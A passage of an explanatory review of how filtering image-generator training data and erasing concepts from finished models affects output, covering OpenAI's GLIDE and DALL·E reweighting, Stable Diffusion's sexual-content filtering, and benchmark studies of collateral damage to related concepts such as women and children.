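OpenAI's filter for people worked well. Nichol and colleagues tried to make the small GLIDE model draw people with specially written prompts, and it never produced a recognisable human. Filtering out children had a weaker effect in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, where the models still drew convincing teenagers. This is probably because those models had learned from many images of adults, while a model trained without people has no similar group to learn from. Removing all people also rules out more legitimate uses, since the filter that keeps the GLIDE model from making deepfakes also keeps it from drawing a nurse for a health leaflet.

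Removing pictures of people from the training data did not remove social stereotypes from the model. Asked for "toys for girls", the filtered model drew more pink toys and stuffed animals than it did for "toys for boys". The filter had discarded pictures of girls, but it would have kept a photograph of a pink toy with no people in it and "girls" in the caption. For "a religious place", the model tended to draw church-like buildings. Nichol and colleagues write that the model "retains, and may even amplify" biases in its data, though they did not compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filter could have made the bias toward churches worse if photographs of temples and mosques include worshippers more often than photographs of churches do, but nobody seems to have checked.

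The filtered model was also worse at things that the filters had not targeted. Nichol and colleagues compared it with an equally small model trained on their full dataset. The filtered model was worse at drawing an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, and much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The researchers suggest that its smaller dataset caused the trouble with symbols. The comparison can't settle this, because the models differed in more than filtering. The researchers had collected the filtered model's pictures separately, with little overlap with the other model's data.

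### Fewer women after a filter for sexual images

In June 2022, OpenAI published *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, Nichol's account of how the company filtered the data for its next image generator. This time the filters targeted graphic violence and sexual content but left ordinary pictures of people in the dataset.

OpenAI started with a few hundred examples for each category and improved its classifiers in rounds. To reduce false positives, people labelled pictures that the current classifier had flagged, most of which it had flagged wrongly. To find pictures that the classifier was missing, a program searched the dataset for images similar to those the classifier tended to get wrong. OpenAI then chose thresholds that would catch nearly all the pictures it wanted to remove, even though many harmless ones would be removed too. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more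 later, but will find it much harder to make the model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed did not violate the company's content policy.

OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent material, as intended, but in some cases it also produced fewer images of women, which OpenAI had not expected. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

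OpenAI offers two explanations for why its filter removed more images of women than of men. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so that even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifiers may also wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often, because of how OpenAI built them or defined the categories. A better classifier would fix only the second problem. OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed.

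To measure the problem, OpenAI compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The captions were a partly independent check on the filters, which used only the images.

These figures confirm that the filters removed women disproportionately, but the difference is too small to explain the CEO result on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the pictures of CEOs in the original data showed women. Removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower that share only to about 19%. So either the filters removed female CEOs far more often than women in general, or the model amplified a small imbalance in its data.

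Some evidence suggests that an image generator could exaggerate a filter's effect on its training data. Most image generators use a technique called guidance, which compares what the model would draw with and without the prompt, then pushes the picture further toward the prompt. Nichol and colleagues found that guidance amplified GLIDE's biases. If it does the same for the ages of mothers, a filter could raise the average age of mothers in generated pictures by more than it raises the average in the data.

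OpenAI counted the words in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes on its computing cluster, and a developer can do this before training anything. Someone planning to filter out children could count "mother", "playground", "school" and "birthday" before and after filtering, and would know which concepts to test. OpenAI's own list included "parent" and "kid", although its account gives figures only for "woman" and "man". Word counts would miss some changes, such as a rise in the average age of the mothers who remain, because captions rarely give a woman's age.

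### How OpenAI reweighted the remaining pictures

OpenAI's fix was reweighting, which it explains with an example about cats and dogs. A dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures. If there are 100 of each to start, 50 cat pictures and 25 dog pictures remain.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 100 | 100 |
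| Pictures after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight (share before ÷ share after) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Pictures after filtering × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A model trained on the filtered pictures would probably draw twice as many cats as dogs. To correct this, a program multiplies each picture's training error (the loss) by the picture's weight. OpenAI doubles the weight of every dog picture, which has the same effect as the weights in the table because those also give dogs twice the weight of cats (1.5 and 0.75).

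In a real dataset, nobody has sorted the pictures into categories or knows which categories the filter has thinned. OpenAI therefore adapted a method from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), by Choi, Grover and colleagues. These researchers had a large, skewed collection of faces and a small, more balanced one, and used a classifier to work out which faces in the large collection should count for more. OpenAI used its unfiltered dataset in place of the balanced collection.

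It took equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each one came from. Every picture in the filtered dataset is also in the unfiltered one, so the classifier can't be certain that a surviving picture came from either. It can learn, though, that pictures of dogs are more common in the unfiltered data, and so give a dog a higher probability of having come from there. OpenAI then calculated

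weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so if the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For the dogs in the table, the correct probability is 0.6, which gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, the same weight as before.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak, putting a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, so that it could not learn the filter's exact rule. A classifier that learned the rule could identify exactly which images had passed the filter. Because those images all appear in both datasets, they would all get the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. A weak classifier learns only broad categories, such as dogs or women, and gives more weight to the remaining images in categories that the filter has reduced.

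When OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with these weights, the results for the prompts where it had noticed a problem became much closer to those of the unfiltered model. It also recounted the caption words, with each caption counting according to its picture's weight. The fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to about 1%, and "man" went from a fall of 6% to a rise of about 1%. (OpenAI's sentence gives these as reductions of 1% and −1% but lists "man" before "woman", the reverse of the order that its earlier figures require. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them the right way round.)

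This is a good result for a correction that did not use the captions, although the weights helped with most, not all, of the words that OpenAI checked. The goal was also modest, because even a perfect correction would bring back the imbalance in the unfiltered model, which already drew more male CEOs than female ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that it aimed only to stop the filter from adding bias.

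The weights also don't bring back any variety. Doubling the weight of 25 dog pictures is like showing the model each one twice, so it still learns from only 25 pictures. Large weights might also make the model copy those pictures. In the same account, OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training pictures, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI did not test whether heavy weighting also leads to copying, but copying would matter a great deal if the pictures were photographs of identifiable children.

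The weights are highest for pictures that resemble what the filter removed. After a child filter, they would therefore help a developer find pictures of the younger mothers needed to correct the age shift, but the developer would still have to keep pictures of children that the filter missed from getting high weights too.

### Why reweighting cannot restore an absent group

Reweighting worked for women because most of the pictures of women remained. To make up for a 14% loss, the remaining pictures need an average weight of only about 1.16. The weight has to be larger when fewer examples remain. GLIDE's people filter missed fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, so restoring people to their original share would take weights of more than 100. The remaining pictures would also be unrepresentative. If the people in them resembled those that the early version of the filter missed, the model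 would learn about people largely from figures who are half hidden or in the dark.

If the filter removed all 100 dogs in the example, their share after filtering would be zero. The weight would be 1/2 divided by 0, which is undefined, and there would be no dogs left to apply it to. Choi and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that their skewed and balanced collections have "the same support", meaning that every kind of picture that can occur in one can also occur in the other.

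Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, worked out what happens when that condition fails. They studied classifiers, not image generators, but the argument carries over. The error that a developer wants to reduce has two parts:

total error = weighted error on groups in the training data + error on groups missing from it

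Reweighting can get the first part right, but it leaves out the second because the training data has no examples to compute it from. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted error is then always lower than the true error, so a developer who tracked it during training would think the model was better than it was.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data covers only the two squares on the left, but the classifier has to tell the colours apart in all four. The reweighting method calculates its weights using one extra point from each square, separate from the training data. In one version of the task, the reweighted classifier did well everywhere because what it had learned on the left also held on the right, but in the other version it failed completely. Their own method succeeded in both because it also trained directly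 on the extra points from the missing squares.

Their solution is to put some examples of the missing group back. This is reasonable when a group is missing by accident, and two points were enough in this very simple task. A developer who left out children on purpose would have to reverse that decision. Reweighting can still help such a developer with mothers and playgrounds, as long as enough pictures of them remain after filtering.

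### Looser filters in DALL·E 3, and later models

OpenAI soon went beyond reweighting and changed the system around the model rather than the training data. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022) reports that after this change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for this next model, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the material it most wanted to keep out, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI writes that this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. The system card repeats the two explanations for the original problem that OpenAI gave in 2022, but does not report how much data the new filters removed or how far the bias fell.

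Looser filters may have led to more suggestive pictures. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced them in response to innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, and OpenAI found this especially noticeable in pictures of women. OpenAI does not attribute the problem to the filters, and the original data may have contained enough sexualised pictures of women to cause it anyway. The company used another classifier to check finished pictures and, when one was flagged, steered a second attempt away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%.

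DALL·E 3 drew too few women for some prompts but not others. In a trial with early users, the people in its pictures were mostly white, young and female. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 drew men far more often than women when the prompt didn't specify a gender, as in "a happy person" or "a doctor". The table compares DALL·E 3 with its successor, the image generator built into GPT-4o.

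| Result for prompts that specify no gender | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for one person: men / women | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% |
| Prompts for a group: men / women | 61% / 35% | 56% / 44% |
| Prompts for one person that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

Even with GPT-4o, more than half of the prompts for one person produced the same gender 20 times in a row. The two findings about DALL·E 3 can both be true, because the early users wrote their own prompts and may have asked for women more often. After the trial, OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT rewrites prompts, to describe a wider range of people. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from these figures what the looser filters did. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat its 2022 experiment with two models that differ only in the filter.

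For GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining bias by training on more diverse examples after the main run. It also let users generate realistic images of children from written prompts, subject to its other rules, but blocked edits to uploaded photographs of children. OpenAI has not made it standard practice to remove a whole group from the training data, as it did for GLIDE.

OpenAI has published less about its filters since then. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) both describe "rigorous filtering" of the training data and classifiers against explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no section on training data. None of the three cards mentions reweighting or reports how much data the filters removed or how often the model draws women. Their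 safety tests measure how well OpenAI's systems keep forbidden pictures and videos from reaching users.

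## Removing sexual images instead of children

A developer who wants to keep children and sexual content apart can remove the sexual content instead of the children, as Stability AI did in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, telling users that an open model can't contain both children and NSFW content ("not safe for work", meaning nudity and sexual material). He said developers therefore had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW".

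### The case for keeping children in the data

Removing sexual content should make abuse images harder to produce, as removing children would, but it leaves pictures of birthday parties, classrooms and playgrounds in the data. The apparent age of mothers in generated pictures should therefore not change, and the model should still be able to draw a seven-year-old for an illustrator. Nudity also has legitimate uses, in art, sexual health and anatomy teaching, but probably fewer than pictures of children do.

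Sexual content is also easier to avoid during data collection. Stability AI reports that it doesn't collect training data from adult websites. A developer can't exclude children this way, because pictures of them appear on almost every kind of site.

Some users objected that the removal limited artistic freedom. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for making sexual images, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting particular subjects. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on sexual content themselves, and that no critic had explained why a developer should publish a model trained on both sexual images and images of children. Because users can train an open model further, the protection lasts only until someone adds the missing images, whichever kind the developer removed.

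### Where "sexually explicit" begins

Sexual content has no boundary as clear as "under 18", which is partly why Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which describes a way to steer an image generator away from inappropriate pictures, used a nudity detector called NudeNet and counted only exposed genitals. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of safety in faster image generators, used the same detector but also counted exposed buttocks and female breasts. A picture of a mother breastfeeding could therefore be counted under the second study's definition but not the first's. Both studies judged generated pictures, but a developer who filters training data also has to decide what counts as sexual.

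Detectors also vary in how much they flag. Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million pictures, and the share flagged ranged from 1.2% to 12.8%. On 1.5 million real web photographs, it ranged from 0.9% to 3.4%. Some of the classifiers also flag violence, weapons and other content, so these ranges overstate any difference in how they flag sex and nudity alone.

Sexual content may be easier to detect than children, even though it is hard to define. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, looks for both in its data. It told Thorn that its detectors for sexual content were about 95% accurate and that its age estimation tools generally did worse, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024). This is weak evidence, because accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare. If 5% of the pictures were sexual, a detector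 that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate.

Removing adult content doesn't remove all abuse material. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that general adult-content filters may miss signs specific to child abuse images, and some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity. A developer who keeps children in the data therefore still needs specialised tools to find this material, and still faces the privacy objection.

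### What developers say they remove

Thorn asked the companies that had signed its principles to report on their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) contains their answers for April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn did not audit these answers. Stability AI published its own report for the same period. Runway, which makes video generators, later described its practice in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). The table summarises the parts of these documents that cover training data.

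| Company | What it says it does | Which half it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | Does not train on sexual content involving minors or adults | Sexual content |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity and excludes certain websites | Sexual content |
| Stability AI | Filters with NSFW classifiers | Sexual content |
| Anthropic | Has begun using a general NSFW filter on pictures collected from the web | Sexual content |
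| Metaphysic | Separates sexual content from depictions of children | Not stated |
| Google | Removes CSAM and other exploitative or illegal content | Not stated |
| Meta | Removes CSAM | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and "other harmful content" | Not stated |

None of the eight companies reports removing ordinary pictures of children. Every company that specifies which of the two it removes says sexual content, although Mistral AI and Anthropic did not offer their own image generators in this period. OpenAI's answer to Thorn is vague, but its system cards describe filters for explicit material and it lets users generate realistic images of children, so it presumably also removes sexual content rather than pictures of children.

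Google's and Meta's answers mainly cover illegal material. This work is necessary, since Google found child sexual abuse material while preparing training datasets in 2025 and reported it to the American clearinghouse for such cases. But both companies had also agreed to address the risk of training on harmless pictures of children alongside adult pornography, and neither explains in its answer how it does so.

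In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI made the more specific promise to "separate" depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training data. A developer could do this by removing either kind of content or by training a different model on each. The company's later report suggests it removed the sexual content, but doesn't give the filter's threshold or the share of images removed. Stability AI had also checked only part of its current data against lists of known abuse images, and found no matches in that part.

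Companies have some reason to be discreet. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that offenders try to get around safeguards, and that published details can help them find vulnerable models. It also lists the effect of incomplete data cleaning as an open problem. A company could help researchers study this by publishing how much data it removed and how its pictures of women and children changed, neither of which seems likely to help an offender much.

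### Stable Diffusion 2 and the missing people

Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had several complaints, with different causes. One was that prompts naming particular artists or celebrities no longer worked as well. Mostaque said Stability AI had not removed the artists' work. The company had replaced the text encoder, and the old one, made by OpenAI, had been trained on data that included many more artists and celebrities.

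The sexual-content filter is a better explanation for the model's trouble generating people. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It said users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, while pictures of architecture, wildlife and landscapes had improved. This is stronger evidence than a user's guess because the company had access to the data, but it gave no figures.

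Stability AI then loosened the filter and fine-tuned version 2.0 to make version 2.1. It reported better anatomy and hands. The new filter still removed adult content but wrongly flagged fewer harmless pictures. If the old filter caused the poorer anatomy in version 2.0, it probably did so mostly by removing ordinary pictures of people, not pornography. OpenAI's sexual and violent content filters for DALL·E 2 also removed mostly harmless pictures, and more of women than of men.

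The comparison between the two versions can't prove that the filter caused the problems with bodies. Stability AI says the newer version had more data and more training as well as a looser filter, and either the extra data or the extra training could improve hands. The company was also promoting a new release, and its post includes no measurement of anatomy. We can be fairly confident that the filter removed many people from the data, but less confident about how much it contributed to those problems.

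A strict filter would also weaken the main argument for this approach. If it discards many pictures of clothed adults, it may well discard harmless pictures of children too, especially those taken at beaches and swimming pools. Stability AI did not report how many pictures of children its filter removed.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users quickly posted many of its failures on online forums. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) shows results for basic prompts, including one for a woman lying on a beach. 404 Media describes mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and reports that other models had mostly stopped making such errors by then.

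These reports show that the model often drew bodies badly, but not why. The technology site Techzine reported that most people discussing the problem online blamed a filter for adult content, and it called this speculation. It supported the idea with an analysis of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an earlier model with different training data. It also pointed out that SDXL Turbo, which Stability AI had released the previous November, did not have the problem.

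Other explanations are at least as plausible. The Medium model has 2 billion parameters (weights), while the planned range went up to 8 billion, so a larger version might have drawn people better. Stability AI also says in its transparency report that it tests models before release and fine-tunes them further to remove any harmful concepts it finds. If it did this to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the fine-tuning might have damaged the model's human figures even if the data filter did not. A user can't tell from a mangled picture which of these causes was responsible.

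To find out what effect filtering out sexual images has, Stability AI would have to train the same model with and without the filter and compare the results before any safety fine-tuning.

### A controlled test with eight million pictures

Friedrich and colleagues ran such a comparison, though not on a Stability AI model. They published a first version in May through DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and later expanded it. Friedrich, the lead author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and provided some of the computing power. The company therefore has an interest in what the study finds about filtering. The team has released its models and annotations to researchers who request access, which makes the work easier to check.

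The main training pictures were all synthetic. About 1.7 million came from a collection of FLUX pictures, 6 million from another called FLUX-Reason-6M, and 1 million from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. After the team prepared the data, 7.94 million unique pictures remained. The safety classifier, LlavaGuard, looked for nine categories of content, from nudity to disasters, and flagged 1.2% of the pictures.

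Besides the models trained with and without the flagged pictures, the team trained two more with those pictures repeated until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the data. Each model generated 30,000 pictures from COCO captions. The team scored the pictures with FID, CLIPScore (how well a picture matches its caption) and ImageReward (predicted human preference).

| Flagged pictures in training data | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
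|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (filtered) | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% (original) | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

The filtered model has the worst FID and ImageReward of the four, but by a small margin. Training on a random 1 million of the original pictures changed FID by 1.6 points, eight times as much as filtering did. Friedrich and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering did not measurably worsen these scores. Filtering also made the model less likely to produce unsafe pictures, though it still produced some.

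The experiment is a limited test of a sexual-content filter, because nudity and sexual content made up only 0.5% of the dataset (about 40,000 pictures, or 41.6% of those flagged). The 5% and 9.6% models don't test stricter filters, because the team made them by adding unsafe pictures rather than removing more harmless ones.

The team trained a model with a much stricter filter, keeping only pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures LlavaGuard had passed, leaving 6.69 million. The team also trained a model on nearly 1.5 million filtered real photographs. These two models are closer to what happened with Stable Diffusion 2, but the team didn't report quality scores for either.

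The study also did not measure how well any of the models drew particular concepts or groups, such as women, children, hands or bodies. The ImageReward score would probably have fallen noticeably if filtering had spoiled most pictures of people, but it could easily have stayed the same if a model failed only on people lying down.

### How far the evidence conflicts

Stability AI used a strict filter on web pictures for Stable Diffusion and lost a large number of pictures of people. In a controlled study, Friedrich and colleagues removed about one picture in eighty from a synthetic dataset and found no general loss of quality. These results are consistent if the loss of quality depends mainly on how many harmless pictures a filter removes.

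Developers can choose very different settings for the same kind of filter. *Haste Makes Waste?* used the NSFW scores that come with LAION's data and kept pictures scoring below 0.2, which it calls a conservative threshold. This kept more than 90% of LAION-Pop, a selected part of LAION-5B. If the filter removed 5% of the pictures, that would be four times the share that Friedrich and colleagues removed.

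The evidence conflicts with a stronger claim, that a model can't learn to draw bodies properly without seeing nudity. Stability AI reported better anatomy in version 2.1 while still excluding adult content, and Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model scored about as well as the others. Neither result is decisive, since the first comes from a company's announcement and the second from scores that don't measure how well a model draws bodies. But they suggest that a developer could remove sexual images with only a modest loss of quality if the filter rarely removes ordinary pictures of people.

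Researchers could test part of this cheaply with the models that Friedrich and colleagues have already trained. They could generate images of women, children, swimmers and people lying down, and have human raters judge the images as Creţu and colleagues did. Comparing the lightly and strictly filtered models would show whether human figures get worse as a filter discards more harmless images.

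## Erasing a concept from a finished model, and what related concepts lose

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and use concept erasure to stop a finished model from producing a chosen concept. This takes much less time than training again. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) timed seven erasure methods, and six took under three hours on a single processor, while Creţu and colleagues' training runs took days.

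Because erasure takes little compute, researchers can erase hundreds of concepts one at a time and compare each altered model with the same original. They have found that erasing one concept often damages others, especially similar ones. Only some of these results apply to filtering training data, because the two techniques affect a model differently.

### Why erasing one concept disturbs another

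A network builds concepts out of internal features, such as a colour or a texture, and many concepts share each feature, so erasing one concept can damage others. Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, and then tested how well the altered models drew other yellow things. The original model drew a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 pictures, and the altered models did so in between 1 and 6. After one erasure method, the model drew bananas in the wrong colour. Ten pictures per word is a small sample, but some of the losses were too large to be chance. With a method called Receler, recognisable lemons fell from 9 pictures in 10 to 1, and yellow birds from 10 to 1.

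The mathematics of a simple erasure method shows how this can happen. Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe UCE, which needs no further training. It edits the matrices through which a caption's numbers enter the denoising network. The developer picks a replacement for the erased concept, often something neutral such as an empty prompt, and a list of concepts to protect. A program then calculates the new matrix W that minimises

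Σ ‖W c − W_old r‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

Here c, r and p are the lists of numbers for an erased concept, its replacement and a protected concept, and W_old is the original matrix. The first sum is zero when a request for the erased concept gives exactly what a request for the replacement gave before the edit. The second sum penalizes changes to the protected concepts.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text encoder represents each word by two numbers, and a developer erases "couch" with the smallest possible change to the matrix. The table shows how far the output for each word moves, with the movement for "couch" set to 1.

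| Word | Its numbers | Movement, nothing protected | Movement, "chair" protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cloud | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.33 |

"Chair" moves almost as far as "couch" because their first numbers are similar. Protecting "chair" prevents this but pushes "cloud" a long way in the opposite direction. A real text encoder uses hundreds of numbers per word, which leaves more room to protect several concepts at once, but a developer has to know which ones to protect.

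Other methods fine-tune the network in many small steps, or leave its weights unchanged and intervene while it generates a picture. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) object that most methods replace the erased concept with one fixed alternative, without considering how that choice affects everything else. Researchers now routinely test for such damage. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a shared system for comparing erasure methods, measures how well a model retains other concepts as one of its standard tests.

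### How much the neighbours lose

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) directly compared how erasing a concept affects similar and unrelated concepts. They erased 79 everyday objects from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. After each erasure, they prompted the model for images of 15 other objects chosen at random and of the five objects most similar to the erased one, chosen using ChatGPT. They used a classifier to check whether each image contained the requested object.

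| Method | Erased object absent when requested by name | Random objects drawn | Similar objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.7% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CA | 16.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| UCE | 82.6% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% |

The original model drew both sets equally well, so the similar objects were not harder to draw. After erasure with ESD, a quarter of the requests for a similar object failed. CA did no damage, but only because it erased very little. Stronger erasure does not always do more harm, however. MACE removed the target more reliably than ESD and harmed similar objects less.

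Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between concepts more finely in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 descriptions, such as "small red metallic chair". They measured how close each description was to the erased concept by comparing the numbers that CLIP assigns to the two phrases, and by counting how many attributes differed. The original model drew about 92% of the concepts it was supposed to keep. After erasure, that fell to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method, and the closest concepts lost the most. When the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, every method left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

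They also found that an erased object's attributes could end up on another object. After they erased "bench", a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. This kind of mistake appeared in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of pictures made after erasure.

Concepts can be related without looking alike, as a mother and a child are. *Erasing More Than Intended?*, by Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), is the most useful study here because it separates different kinds of relationship. The team collected related concepts using language models and a standard hierarchy of picture categories, and people then removed any that the original model could not draw well. The team used CLIP to judge whether the pictures matched the prompts.

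| Relationship | Erased concept and a neighbour | Original | After MACE | After Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that look alike | Cat, tiger | 85.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Artists with similar styles | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.0% | 49.2% | 22.8% |
| Members of one category | Goldfish, guppy | 92.1% | 66.9% | 36.7% |
| Words that often go together | Sun, moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 57.5% |

The percentages are averages over 8 to 15 erased concepts. The last row is the closest to the case of mothers and children, and it suggests that association alone can cause damage. It is not proof, because the sun and the moon also look alike, as bright discs in the sky. UCE did much less harm than the other methods, with 86.1% in that row. But a picture can still be recognisable and be worse than before. When 11 people compared pictures of neighbouring concepts made before and after UCE erasure, they generally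 thought the originals were better and less distorted.

Aggregate metrics can miss these losses, as they did when Creţu and colleagues filtered out children. Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP placed closest to each erased concept and asked the model for a picture of each word. When they erased celebrities with MACE, the share of pictures that showed the requested word fell from 48% to 24%. Over the same test, the model's FID improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0.

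### Predicting and preventing the damage

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, found that a developer who checked only the concepts most similar to the erased one would miss a lot of the damage. They took 100 famous people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, erased each one separately with three methods, and tested every altered model on the other 99 items in the same set. This took 900 altered models and 360,000 pictures. None of their four measures of similarity predicted the damage reliably. In one of the more predictable cases, the correlation was −0.28, so similarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

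Similarity predicted the worst damage better than it predicted damage overall. With one method, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five most damaged in 56 cases out of 100, compared with about five expected by chance. The weak overall correlation may also be partly due to the study's design. All dog breeds are fairly alike, so comparing them covers a much narrower range of similarity than comparing a chair with a cloud. A programming mistake also made the measurements for people and scenes noisier. Similarity is therefore a reasonable way to choose which concepts to test first, but a low similarity score does not show that a concept is safe from damage.

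Erasing a concept does much less damage to related concepts when the protected examples are closely related to it too. Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" three times, each time with a different set of protected examples, and scored how well pictures of an indoor basketball court matched their prompt. The score fell by 12.4 points with the usual mixture of examples, by 15.5 when the set included no sports scenes, and by less than 0.1 when it included only sports scenes. The test was small, with one erased concept and ten scenes, but the difference is large.

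Amara and colleagues found that this protection can undo some of the erasure. When they erased "cat" and protected tigers and panthers, pictures of those animals improved, though not to their original quality. Protecting unrelated things such as houses and boats did not help. But the more similar animals they protected, the more cats reappeared in the model's pictures. A developer erasing children would face the same problem with young-looking adults, who probably need the most protection and share the most features with children.

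### When the subject is people

None of these benchmarks reports separate results for erasing an age group, a sex or an ethnicity. Saha and colleagues and *EMMA* both started from a standard list of 80 objects and dropped "person". *EMMA* gives several reasons, including ethical concerns about treating people as objects and the difficulty of assessing the removal when pictures of things like backpacks often contain people. This co-occurrence also causes side effects in filtering, so the benchmarks leave out the case that would be most informative about it.

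*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes the nearest test, an attempt to erase naked men from Stable Diffusion while keeping naked women, and the reverse. The method trains a second, smaller network to break the model's internal activity into features that are as separate as possible, then suppresses only those linked to the target. When targeting one sex, it kept more of the other than an earlier method of the same kind did. This suggests that a developer could avoid some of the damage by editing more precisely. However, the test measured only nudity and overall picture quality, so it does not show what happened to clothed men or women.

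Erasing something else can also change how a model draws people. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, by Wei and colleagues (a different Wei from the lead researcher on *EMMA*), examines methods for removing sexual and other unsafe content. Some of these methods increased the model's existing biases by up to six times. Wei and colleagues trace the increase to bias in the synthetic pictures that developers use during erasure. If most of those pictures show one sex, the model learns something about that sex as well as about the content.

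Their remedy is to change the mix of examples, using Bayesian optimisation to look for a good compromise between safety and fairness. A program tries one mix, measures the result and uses it to choose the next. This approach lets a developer generate more of whatever is missing, whereas OpenAI's reweighting could only use pictures that had passed the filter.

Other tests found smaller or opposite changes. *EMMA* measured whether a model's pictures of "a person" were closer to its pictures of men than to those of women. The original model scored 0.005, where zero means no difference. ESD raised the score to between 0.007 and 0.014, whatever the team erased, and the other methods gave mixed results. *EMMA* also concludes that ESD increases ethnic bias, but the scores it reports for Black people moved in the opposite direction. The differences are tiny and have no margins of error, so they are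 weak evidence either way.

When Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased individual famous people from a model, its stereotyped associations mostly became weaker, including the one between men and politics. They suggest that erasure damaged the model's knowledge in general, including its biases. A fall in measured bias is therefore not always an improvement, because the model may only have become worse at drawing politicians.

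### What a model puts in the gap

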